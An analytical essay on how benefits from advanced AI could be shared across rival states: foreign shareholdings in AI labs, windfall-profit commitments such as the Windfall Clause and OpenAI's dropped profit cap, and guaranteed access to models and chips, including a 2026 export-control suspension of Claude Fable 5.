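Most of the large foreign shareholders are state-backed funds from small, rich countries that are friendly to the United States:

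| Investor | Country | Stakes in |
|---|---|---|
| MGX | United Arab Emirates | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI |
| QIA | Qatar | Anthropic, xAI |
| HUMAIN | Saudi Arabia | xAI |
| GIC | Singapore | Anthropic |
| SoftBank (a listed company) | Japan | OpenAI |

Anthropic at first refused money from the Gulf on moral and national security grounds but later changed its mind, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). MGX had a paper gain of about $20 billion on Anthropic at the end of Anthropic's first day of trading, according to Gulf News' *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*. MGX's stake must be worth more than that gain, so it must be more than 1% of the company. SoftBank has a larger stake in OpenAI, which was about 11% at the end of 2025.

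Large stakes have become very expensive. Emirati funds have discussed investing up to $10 billion in OpenAI at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, which would buy them about 0.7%, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI in US$30 billion round talks with UAE funds, BlackRock* (2026). At the offering price, 20% of Anthropic would have cost $300 billion. MGX hopes to manage a third of that amount in total, according to NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund*. China could afford such a stake from its central bank's reserves of more than $3 trillion, but few other governments could.

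### What keeps Chinese investors out

Banks handling Anthropic's offering refused orders from institutions in mainland China and Hong Kong, or warned these institutions that they were unlikely to receive shares. The banks acted partly because of American rules on trade in defence goods, according to unnamed sources in Gestión's *Anthropic excluye a inversionistas de China y Hong Kong*. The offering document did not ban investors from either place. Some investors looked for ways around the banks' restrictions, and the family office of one Chinese technology founder placed orders through a trust in the British Virgin Islands.

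SpaceX had also excluded Chinese investors from its share offering in June, and OpenAI was likely to do the same, according to The Business Times' *China investors being shut out as some American AI firms, including SpaceX* (2026). But Gestión notes that Chinese investors could buy SpaceX shares once trading began.

Influence is much harder to buy. ProPublica reports that the United States heavily regulates Chinese investment in its military contractors but doesn't ban it. A government committee, CFIUS, can block foreign investments that give the investor control, and sometimes large minority stakes. It can also allow an investment but limit the investor's votes and access to information. In February 2025, the White House said it would restrict Chinese investment in American AI but would still let all foreigners buy passive stakes, which carry no votes, board seats or access to technology.

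China also restricts American investment in its AI companies. In 2026 it told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance, three of its main AI developers, to refuse American capital unless they had approval, according to BeInCrypto's *China Orders Three AI Giants to Reject US Investment*. The United States has limited its citizens' investments in Chinese AI since January 2025. A share swap between the two countries would therefore require both governments to reverse their policies.

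### Public funds for people who can't buy shares

Governments could buy AI shares on behalf of citizens who have no savings. Bostrom cites several such proposals, including Epstein's 2025 plan for sovereign wealth funds for advanced AI and a British plan for an "AI bond". Governments could borrow to buy the shares and repay the debt from the returns. Norway already does something similar with its oil money, through a fund that owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, including shares in Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia.

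Most funds of this kind serve only the citizens of the country that owns them. Bostrom briefly raises the possibility of a fund under UN control, which would reach across borders, but he doesn't say who would pay for it. Buying 1% of Anthropic at the offering price would have cost $15 billion, more than four times the UN's regular budget for 2026. Divided among everyone in the world, that stake would be worth less than $2 per person, and less than $200 even if Anthropic's value grew a hundredfold.

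A UN fund could hold a larger stake if companies or the US government donated the shares. The donation would be a side payment, unlike a sale at the market price. American officials would probably also worry less about a UN fund with non-voting shares than about a fund run by a rival state. Even MGX, a fund from a friendly country, has the Emirates' national security adviser as its chairman.

### Would property law protect the shares?

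Bostrom believes that shareholders' rights would survive the arrival of AGI better than a new treaty. His argument has four premises:

1. American law protects a foreigner's shares better than it protects a foreign government's rights under a treaty.
2. Many powerful people own shares, in the United States and abroad.
3. They would all be worse off if the government stopped respecting shareholders' property.
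4. They are strong enough to prevent this, even when the company becomes enormously valuable.

The United States has broken international agreements before. In 1943, Roosevelt promised Churchill cooperation on atomic energy, and the two later agreed to continue it after the war, but Congress ended it in 1946. Congress can override any treaty with a later law, leaving the other side no remedy in American courts. By contrast, the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and foreign shareholders can sue for compensation.

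But a government can make property useless to its owner without taking it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves within days. Russia still owns the money but can't spend it. Most of it is in Europe, and the EU has been sending most of the profits to Ukraine. In December 2025, EU leaders decided to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine instead of using the reserves, partly because Belgium feared legal claims. Property law therefore gave Russia some protection even during a war. But if the United States froze Chinese shares in the same way, China would receive no dividends and couldn't sell them. Bostrom acknowledges that American law allows such freezes in an emergency.

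A government can also take control of a foreign-owned company without taking ownership. In September 2025, the Dutch government gave itself the power to block decisions at Nexperia, a chipmaker in the Netherlands that belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. A court then suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive and put an administrator in charge of nearly all of Wingtech's shares. China responded by stopping exports from Nexperia's factory in Guangdong, which packaged most of its chips, and carmakers around the world began to run short of chips. The Dutch government suspended its order in November, though the court's measures stayed in force. China evidently got more bargaining power from its control of the factory than from Wingtech's shares.

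ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, lost control of the app's US business despite having powerful American shareholders. Some of these wealthy investors had close ties to politicians, but in 2024 Congress ordered ByteDance to sell the business or close it. An appeals court rejected the claim that this was a taking of property without compensation, and in January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law against a free speech challenge from ByteDance and TikTok. A year later, a joint venture took over. ByteDance kept 19.9%, some of its existing investors received 30.1%, and new investors got the other half. The new investors included MGX, according to *Abu Dhabi's MGX participates in Anthropic's $30 billion Series G funding* (Combs, 2026). The American investors may have helped win the many delays before the sale, but they could protect their own money without protecting ByteDance's control.

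The main weakness of the third premise is that American shareholders can defend their own property without defending a rival's, and they might even profit from the rival's loss. If China owns 20% of an AI company and the US government cancels those shares, everyone else's claim on the profits grows by a quarter. An American shareholder who cares only about money is then worse off only if the cancellation raises his own chance of losing everything by more than 20 percentage points.

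Something like this happened to the drug company Merck during the First World War, when the US government seized the American firm because its owners were German. In 1919, George Merck, who headed the family's American branch, bought it back at a government auction with the help of two Wall Street banks. The German and American companies are still separate.

The fourth premise is doubtful too. Bostrom says that AGI companies would be tempting targets for nationalisation, because they would be very rich, would employ few people and might be blamed for mass unemployment. He hopes that influential shareholders would resist, and in an ordinary American political dispute they might succeed. But if AGI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and police, the government would depend much less on rich people's support.

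The rich have less power in China. In 2020, the authorities stopped Ant Group's share offering, which would have been the world's largest, days after the company's founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulators. Wealthy Chinese who owned shares in OpenAI might hope that their government wouldn't attack the company's data centres, but they could hardly prevent an attack.

### Rivals may hold shares and still race

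Bostrom concedes that China might build its own AGI even if it owned many American shares and trusted the United States to respect them. China would still fear that the United States might refuse to sell it the best systems. Very rapid growth in one country could also upset the military balance, even if foreigners shared in the profits. He says that shareholding "is certainly not enough" to make rivals give up their own projects at present, although it might make them hurry a little less. It could be the deciding factor if racing became obviously and extremely dangerous.

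The share swap example supports the modest version of this claim. Without the swap, the winning country gets all of the profits and the loser gets none, a difference of 100 percentage points. With it, the winner gets 80% and the loser 20%, so the difference falls to 60 points. Both countries then have less to gain by rushing, but the swap covers only income and doesn't reduce the fear of being disarmed.

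A state that owns shares in foreign AI companies can still build its own models. Abu Dhabi has stakes in three leading American developers, yet it has trained its own Falcon models. China has far stronger reasons to want its own systems than the Emirates, which are friendly to the United States and have good access to American technology. Dividends from American companies could even help pay for Chinese data centres.

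### The four questions

After the shift in power, the weaker side still has any dividends already received, the money from any shares already sold, and any of the company's data centres on its territory. Its remaining shares are only as safe as the American legal system, and a state that bought at the market price may have spent a lot of cash on them.

The stronger side would lose foreign capital and frighten other investors if it broke the deal. This would do serious harm while AI companies need to raise tens of billions of dollars at a time, but it would matter much less once they could fund themselves entirely from profits. The weaker side could retaliate against American property on its territory, but this would hurt only while that property was important to the American economy.

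A freeze would be public immediately, but it would also take effect immediately, so shareholders would have no time to sell. A slower breach could be harder to recognise. The company might issue new shares to favoured investors, sell its best services cheaply to its own government, or never pay dividends. Each of these could have an innocent explanation, and shareholders could spend years in court arguing over whether it was a breach.

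Shareholding doesn't reduce the shift in power and may increase it, because investors who buy new shares pay for the leader's chips and data centres. A company that sold voting shares to a rival state would share a little control, but the limits on those votes would probably be strictest for China. Shareholding therefore offers the most to friendly countries that want part of the income, and much less to a government that fears for its security.

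## Windfall commitments: promises to share profits that do not yet exist

A windfall commitment is a promise to give away part of future profits if they become extremely large. It costs its beneficiaries nothing, whereas buying shares takes money now, and many countries have little to spare.

### The Windfall Clause

The best-known version comes from *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a report from an Oxford research centre. A company that signed would have to donate part of its pre-tax profits in any year when they were a large enough fraction of gross world product, the annual value of everything the world produces. The report counts profits as a true windfall once they reach about 1% of gross world product. Measuring profits this way allows for growth, because a profit that seems huge today might be ordinary in an economy ten times as large.

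The report offers this schedule as an illustration:

| Part of the year's profits, as a share of world product | Share of that part the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The rates work like income tax brackets. A company with profits of 2% of world product would owe nothing on the first 0.1%, a hundredth of the next 0.9%, and a fifth of the last 1%:

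$$0 \times 0.1 + 0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.20 \times 1 = 0.209$$

A company whose profits equaled 2% of world product would owe 0.209% of world product, about a tenth of its profits. World product is now roughly $120 trillion a year, so the company would earn $2.4 trillion and owe about $250 billion. That is more than the governments of rich countries spend on foreign aid each year.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would owe anything yet, because even their reported revenue is well below the first profit threshold of about $120 billion. Axios put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at close to $70 billion in September 2026, and Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion, both citing unnamed sources. Some older companies would owe a little. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, only Saudi Aramco was in the second bracket, where payments begin. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned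 more than $130 billion after tax in 2025 and would now owe a few hundred million dollars.

The clause would be a contract between the company and a distributor, an organisation that receives the money and spends it for humanity's benefit. The distributor would take on duties in return, such as setting up aid programmes, because courts enforce an exchange more readily than a promised gift. In the United States, a promise to a charity can be binding even without an exchange, although some states require that somebody has acted on it. The small payments in the second bracket would help to show that the company meant to be bound, and would give the distributor some practice before the sums became enormous.

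The report does not specify who would get the money. If the distributor divided it equally among the world's people, China's share would be about 17% of the $250 billion, or $43 billion, which is 1.8% of the company's profits. In the earlier side-payment example, the weaker side would accept no less than 7.2% of the prize. The clause might help poor countries a great deal, but it offers a rival government very little in exchange for giving up a race.

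### Why signing early looks cheap

A company that signs a windfall commitment today will probably never earn the profits it promises to share. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, in a world economy of $268 trillion. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year forever. Investors care less about distant costs, and at a discount rate of 10% a year, those payments have a present cost of $65 billion. Multiplying by the 1% chance gives an expected cost of $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015.

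The price rises steeply as the profits become more likely and closer in time. If the same company had a 30% chance of reaching those profits in five years, the same calculation would put the price at about $865 billion, over 1,300 times as much.

The legal case for the clause also depends on early signing. Directors of an American company can give away its money only if they reasonably believe the gift serves the company. Signing the clause might win the company loyal customers, make it easier to hire researchers, and reduce the risk that an angry government would seize its assets. Courts should judge the directors' belief by what they knew when they signed. The report compares the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were reasonable pay at the time and brought him more than $5.3 billion when he exercised them.

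The low expected cost of signing also makes a signature less informative. A company with almost no chance of winning risks little by signing, while the likely winner has the most reason to refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this and call the project time-sensitive. Much of the time for securing commitments may already have passed, since investors would hardly value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion if they thought very large profits were a remote possibility.

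### A model of companies that race with a pledge

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, ask whether competing companies would want to sign such a clause. They start from an AI race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Each company has a capability $c$, which determines how fast it could build transformative AI without precautions. It chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1, which is also the chance of avoiding a disaster if it wins. Safety slows a company down, so the one with the highest $c - s$ wins.

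A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and $1 - e$ to each loser, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The number $e$, called "enmity", is how bad it is to see a rival win, where 1 means as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the companies know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below $s - \Delta$. The runner-up's expected payoff would then be slightly less than $s - \Delta$, compared with $(1-e)s$ if it let the leader win. It therefore does better by overtaking if $s$ is above $\Delta/e$, so $\Delta/e$ is the most safety the leader can choose without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity $e$ of 0.5, safety is 0.4, and the race ends in disaster 60% of the time.

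Now suppose the winner has to give away part of the prize to causes the companies quite like, so that each values a donated dollar at 70% of a dollar it keeps. Losing hurts less because the winner keeps less, and the runner-up has less reason to cut corners. The leader can then be more careful without being overtaken. Putting these numbers into the model gives:

| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of avoiding disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Runner-up's expected payoff |
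|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 68% | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 68% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The leader does twice as well by promising away two-thirds of the prize, since without the promise it would probably have destroyed the prize.

The clause takes effect only if every company signs, so no company risks being the only one to give. In the paper's standard example, two companies that don't yet know who is ahead would both agree to pledge everything if they valued a donated dollar at least about 60% as much as a dollar they kept. They become more willing as the race gets more dangerous, for example when more companies join or the competitors are more evenly matched.

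Bova and colleagues conclude that companies would rarely want to leave after learning who was ahead, and that the likely winner would want a weaker clause but would still prefer the original to none. This seems too strong, because if the leader is far enough ahead to be completely safe and still win, the clause only costs it money, as the paper's own analysis of separate cases shows. In the standard example, where capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and enmity is 0.5, the gap between two companies is that large about 56% of the time. Such a leader would rather have no clause, even though its rivals are the ones who most need it.

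Another problem is that the model leaves out the winner's option to refuse to pay after the race, because it subtracts the donation from the winner's payoff automatically. Once the danger has passed, the leader in the last row of the table would have 0.80 if it paid and 1 if it didn't. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. They reply that companies have a strong incentive to find credible ways to commit themselves, which is true but doesn't show that such ways exist.

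The model also assumes that the prize is divisible and interchangeable, like money, so it is of little use for understanding governments that compete for security or control. Bova and colleagues leave competitors other than companies to later research.

### OpenAI's profit cap

One leading developer did make a windfall commitment. In 2019, OpenAI, until then purely a non-profit, created a company that could raise money from investors, and capped their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, so $10 million could become at most $1 billion. According to OpenAI's announcement, anything above the caps would go to the non-profit. OpenAI negotiated each later investor's cap separately and expected to set those caps lower.

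This was far more generous than the Windfall Clause, because the non-profit would receive everything above the caps. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned in 2020 that if the company succeeded, it might capture almost unlimited value, and that this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposed OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes the remark.

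In May 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would drop the cap and give everyone ordinary stock. He wrote in a letter published by OpenAI that the cap "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world with many successful AGI companies. He also wanted easier access to capital, according to Fortune (2025). SoftBank had promised to invest $30 billion but could have cut this to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*.

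OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and received a stake of roughly 26%, worth about $130 billion. It will get more shares if the company reaches a certain valuation, according to *Built to benefit everyone*, a statement by the chair of OpenAI's board (Taylor, 2025).

Whether the non-profit lost money depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. Suppose, purely for illustration, that all the investors' caps added up to $500 billion:

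| Total that OpenAI eventually pays out | Non-profit's part under the caps | Non-profit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $676 billion | $176 billion | $176 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.5 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The non-profit does better under the new terms if OpenAI is an ordinary success and much worse if it earns the kind of fortune Altman worried about in 2020. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger thezvi calls the change an expropriation and doubts that the company will honour the promise of extra shares.

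OpenAI dropped the cap because it still needed investors and they wanted better terms, not because it had become too powerful for anyone to hold it to its word. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who protect the public's interest in charities, negotiated with OpenAI for nearly a year and obtained several changes, but OpenAI still removed the cap. The excess profits were in principle meant to benefit everyone, but the public had no vote on the decision.

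The Windfall Clause might be harder to rewrite than OpenAI's promise, because the distributor would be a separate party to the contract and could refuse changes. OpenAI's non-profit controlled the company making the promise. An independent non-profit would at least have had no stake in helping that company raise money.

### Microsoft's rights after AGI

OpenAI made a second promise about the distant future, which concerned the use of its systems. When Microsoft first invested in July 2019, OpenAI made it the preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI" technologies. Once OpenAI reached AGI, Microsoft's commercial rights would end. In Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, a programmer traces what became of this clause through the companies' own statements and one press report:

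- **2019:** OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is hard to test in court.
- **2023:** A new, unpublished agreement reportedly counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could earn about $100 billion in profits, the most its early investors were entitled to.
- **October 2025:** If OpenAI declared that it had AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to confirm this. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's secret research methods would end when the panel did so, or in 2030 if that came first.
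- **27 February 2026:** The two companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for recognising it had not changed.
- **27 April 2026:** They announced new terms that replaced the milestone with dates.

According to Fortune (2025), the October agreement also gave Microsoft a 27% stake worth about $135 billion and access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, even if the panel confirmed that a model was AGI. This had already removed much of the original limit.

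Under the April terms, Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", according to Microsoft (2026). The statement does not mention AGI, but Willison and The Decoder concluded that the AGI clause was gone.

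OpenAI and Microsoft changed the contract by agreement, and each gained something. OpenAI can now sell through any cloud provider and has a limit on what it owes, while Microsoft no longer has to fear losing its rights because of an announcement about AGI. But the original clause was also meant to keep the most powerful systems out of one company's commercial control. The public had an interest in that but took no part in the negotiations.

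The dispute over what counts as AGI also shows the value of a measurable trigger. As AGI came closer, billions of dollars depended on a definition that the two companies could read differently. A fixed date leaves nothing to argue about, and a profit threshold set as a share of world product, though less certain than a date, is much clearer than "AGI". Auditors can check profits, and the World Bank already publishes estimates of world product.

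### Sharing the wealth of the seabed

States have made a windfall commitment too. In the 1970s, many people expected fortunes from the potato-sized lumps of nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese on the deep ocean floor. No country owns that part of the seabed. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, declared the minerals there the common heritage of mankind and imposed heavy duties on anyone who mined them.

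A mining company had to pay $1 million a year until it started commercial production. After that it could pay either 5% of the value of its metals, later rising to 12%, or a smaller charge plus 35% to 70% of part of its net proceeds. It also had to identify two mining sites of equal estimated value and leave one for developing countries or the Enterprise, a mining company that the new International Seabed Authority would run. If the Enterprise couldn't buy the necessary technology on the open market, the company had to sell it that technology on fair commercial terms.

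The Reagan administration refused to sign the convention, objecting among other things to the forced sale of technology and to limits on production. Most other industrial countries also stayed out. By the early 1990s, metal prices were low, nobody was mining, and the convention was about to come into force with almost none of the states that had the money and technology to mine.

The members therefore rewrote the deal in an agreement adopted in July 1994, which removed the compulsory technology sales, the production limits and the detailed payment schedule. Future payments would have to be similar to those for mining on land. Rich states no longer had to pay for the Enterprise's first mine, and the agreement reserved a seat on the Authority's council for the United States if it joined. It kept the reserved sites and the principle of sharing. Most industrial countries then joined. The United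 States signed the agreement, but the Senate has never approved it or the convention.

In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under a 1980 American law, including in international waters. Within days, The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary to mine in the Pacific. The Authority and China objected that nobody may mine there without the Authority's permission. The 1980 law had come with a small tax that paid into a fund for sharing revenue with other countries, but the tax expired in 1990 before there was any revenue. Trump's order did ask officials to report on whether an international system for sharing benefits was feasible, though the United States would have helped to choose the terms of any such system.

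The United States never made the 1982 promise, so it did not break it. The seabed regime's weakness was instead that the strongest state could refuse to join, get better terms, and still stay out. The sharing duties also shrank before anyone had earned money from commercial mining. Promising early was easy for countries, but weakening the terms was just as easy, because developing countries were giving up money that nobody yet had.

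Supporters of the 1994 agreement could reasonably reply that strict duties would have been worthless unless the states able to mine took part, and that a smaller share was better than nothing. The same defence applies equally well to OpenAI's decision to drop its cap to raise money, and every future signatory that finds its promise too expensive will be able to use it.

### Hidden profits, greedy governments and earlier ownership

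A company that owes a fifth of its profits has a reason to reduce them. It might assign its earnings to a subsidiary or sell its best AI systems to a company that has not signed the commitment. O'Keefe and colleagues would count the whole corporate group's profits, wherever it earned them. Selling the systems would not help much either, because the sale price would count as profit. Paying everything out to shareholders first would be illegal if the company already owed the money.

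Reinvestment is harder to prevent. A company could spend $2 trillion a year on chips and data centres, report no profit, and keep growing more powerful while owing nothing. The report suggests basing the obligation on the company's market value, which managers can't lower without upsetting shareholders. But the company might then owe money it didn't have. Neither profit nor market value captures the value of a system that its owner uses for surveillance or weapons instead of selling it.

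The home government could also take the money before the company shares it. The clause does not bind Congress, which could tax a windfall at 60% or nationalise the company. The report supports taxation and suggests that a fair, global tax could replace the clause. Its main argument for the clause over a national tax is that tax revenue would go overwhelmingly to the citizens of one country. It also suggests that a promise to share might make governments less eager to seize the profits, since people who expected a payment would object.

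The report's own historical example is not very encouraging. The Belgian company Union Minière made huge profits from Congolese uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare because it was worried about criticism and nationalisation. The governor turned it down to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits.

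The main problem for a rival state is that a company's contract can't restrain the government that regulates it. China has more to fear from the US government than from an AI company. A treaty could bind the government too, but it would have the same weaknesses as the seabed regime.

Saffron Huang and Sam Manning, writing in *Noema* in 2025, argue more broadly that societies shouldn't let wealth and power become concentrated and then rely on redistribution to repair the damage. They favour "predistribution", which means spreading capital, access to AI and the ability to benefit from it before the gains arrive. People who already own something have more bargaining power than people waiting for a payment.

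O'Keefe and colleagues give the main counterargument, that large stakes in AI companies are expensive and boards often defend themselves against any buyer who gets 10% or 15% of the shares. A distant and unlikely obligation is much easier for a company to accept. Their report also describes a compromise in which the distributor receives bonds now that turn into shares only if the company earns windfall profits. The distributor would then own part of the company and not have to ask for a new payment each year.

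OpenAI's restructuring can be seen as a trade in which the non-profit gave up its claim on profits above the caps, which would have been nearly all profits if they became extremely large, and received shares worth $130 billion. It can sell the shares or borrow against them, which it could hardly have done with the old claim. The shares may well be worth more to someone who doubts that a company with a decisive strategic advantage would pay out trillions. But a government could still freeze them or take control of the company, as with any foreign shareholding.

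### The four questions

After the shift, the weaker side holds a contract and whatever the distributor has already received, which would be very little under the illustrative schedule. If the company had issued bonds that convert into shares, the distributor would also own part of the company, but that ownership would depend on the law of the stronger side's country.

A company that refused to pay the windfall it had promised would lose a lawsuit and its good name. Those losses would matter much less to a company that could replace its employees with AI and had its government's support than to one that still needs customers, employees and the courts. A rival state has no extra way to punish the company, because the state gave nothing in return for the promise and so has nothing to take back.

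A missed payment would be public within a year, though the shift might take less time. Understated profits could stay hidden for longer. Renegotiation is easier to see, as in the OpenAI and seabed cases, but usually only after the parties have agreed on the new terms.

A windfall commitment doesn't change the size of the shift, because the company gives nothing away until it has won. In the model by Bova and colleagues, a credible pledge would slow the race and make it safer, but the winner would still have the most powerful systems.

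## Guaranteed access to models, chips and computing capacity

A promise to share profits helps only if the receiver can buy what it needs with the money. With advanced AI it may not be able to, because a government can forbid its companies to sell to foreigners. An access guarantee addresses this problem by promising another party that it may use AI models, chips or computing capacity on stated terms.

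Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), distinguish three ways to share the benefits of AI across borders:

- **Development resources:** computing power, data, trained people and knowledge of training methods, with which a country can build its own systems.
- **Access to systems:** the use of finished models through an application, through a connection to the company's servers, or by downloading a copy.
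- **Financial proceeds:** part of the profits or tax revenue from AI.

Windfall commitments and most of the value of foreign shares belong to the third group. Access guarantees belong to the first two.

The value of a guarantee depends heavily on the price of access and which model it covers. In early 2025, moderate use of a leading model cost about $18 a month, which Dennis and colleagues put at 17% of monthly GDP per person in Ethiopia. Guaranteed access to a named model loses most of its value when a better one comes out. If the guarantee instead covers "the best model", someone has to check that the company hasn't kept a better one for itself.

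### How easily the giver can take it back

The main forms of access differ most in how easily the giver can withdraw them. The table starts with the easiest.

| Form of access | What the receiver holds | How the giver can withdraw it | What the receiver still has afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote use of a model | An account | Switch it off within hours | Work it has already done with the model |
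| Reserved computing time abroad | A contract, and copies of its own models and data if it kept them | Close the account | Its own models, if it can find somewhere else to run them |
| Chips on the receiver's soil | The machines | Refuse to sell spare parts and newer chips | Computing capacity that slowly goes out of date |
| Model weights in the receiver's hands | A working copy of the model | It can't, in practice | The model, as long as it has chips to run it |

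Dennis and colleagues say one advantage of cloud computing is that a provider can grant, adjust or withdraw it as needed. This is also the main drawback for a receiver that worries about the provider's intentions. Chips would become easier to withdraw if manufacturers built in hardware that enforces conditions of use.

The safest kind of access to give is also the easiest to withdraw. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests, ban users and fix flaws quickly, but it can use the same controls to cut off a whole country. A company that hands over the weights loses these controls, and the receiver can remove the model's safeguards.

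Withdrawal also does more harm the longer the receiver has relied on the access. Suppose access is worth 10 a year to a country. If it is refused access before it starts using the model, it loses 10. Once its hospitals, tax offices and power companies depend on the model, it might lose another 15 through the disruption of a sudden cut-off, so the leader could demand concessions worth up to 25 for one more year. Dennis and colleagues warn that an arrangement that starts out favourable can become a means of coercion in this way. They also describe a quicker method, in which a leading state restricts trade that would have happened anyway and then offers to lift the restriction in return for something it wants.

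### Access in exchange for restraint

The leader may want the receiver to limit its own dangerous projects in return for access. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 set the precedent. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, the members promised one another the fullest possible exchange of peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

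O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, draws loosely on this bargain. Cullen O'Keefe, who was also the lead author of *The Windfall Clause*, proposes that the United States and its democratic allies found a group whose members make three commitments:

1. They regulate frontier AI at home according to common safety standards, and watch the largest users of computing power to find out who is building it.
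2. The members that gain most from AI share the benefits, especially with poorer members. These could choose among subsidised use of models, computing capacity reserved for running them, help with adapting them to local needs, training and cash.
3. They keep dangerous systems out of the hands of non-members, partly through export controls on chips and cloud computing.

The second commitment compensates members for accepting the first, and the third stops outsiders from undercutting both. Experts from a central organisation would check compliance, and members would assess one another. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and software. Losing that access was a serious threat in 2024, because the United States and its allies contributed more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

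O'Keefe warns that a country might leave with the chips and model weights it had received, so he wants benefits that are "robust to their defection", which in practice means benefits the group can withdraw. He says much less about defection by the leading member, though he suggests that members may eventually want procedures to restrain powerful states from acting alone on export controls.

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues propose an international organisation that would certify countries, rather than companies, for supervising AI properly. Certified countries would refuse imports from uncertified countries if they were made with AI, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. The scheme resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty in making access depend on restraint, but its closer models are the international bodies that oversee civil aviation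 and combat money laundering. If a country fails an aviation safety audit, for example, its airlines may be unable to open new routes to the United States.

Certification has one advantage over *Chips for Peace* for the weaker side, because it could also be used against the leader. If the United States lost its certificate, its companies would lose export markets. But other countries would have to enforce this, and the more they depended on American AI, the less willing they would be. The scheme also leaves out military AI, which rivals fear most.

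Neither bargain suits China well. The Non-Proliferation Treaty appealed mainly to countries that had no bomb and could do without one, while the Soviet Union joined as a nuclear power and kept its arsenal. China would give up a programme that might make it the leader in AI, in return for access that other countries could cut off. O'Keefe leaves open whether China could join. He notes that it is trying to build an independent chip industry, and if it succeeds, the threat to cut it off will lose most of its force.

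### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

The United States showed in June 2026 how quickly it could withdraw remote access, even from its allies. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, for defending computer systems.

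Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the US government learned of their report. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic under export control law to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans.

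The export controls came first, and Anthropic then suspended access worldwide to comply with them. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known time the United States has used export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

It is less clear whether the order was justified. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it also says government researchers tested its safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. Some reports suggested officials feared a China-linked group would exploit the weakness, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) notes that this rests on anonymous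 sources.

On 26 June, the government allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter did not mention Fable, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable became available again the next day. According to The Next Web, Anthropic promised in return to search its models for security problems and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious use, and to help write standards for later models. The Commerce Department can still withdraw access at its discretion, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a republished Axios article.

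The episode was a mild test in some ways, since the shutdown was short and Anthropic's other models stayed available. It also wasn't aimed at a rival, since Anthropic already didn't offer its models in China. But no foreign government had a right to be consulted, and a contract with Anthropic would not have helped, because the company had to obey the order whatever it had promised its customers.

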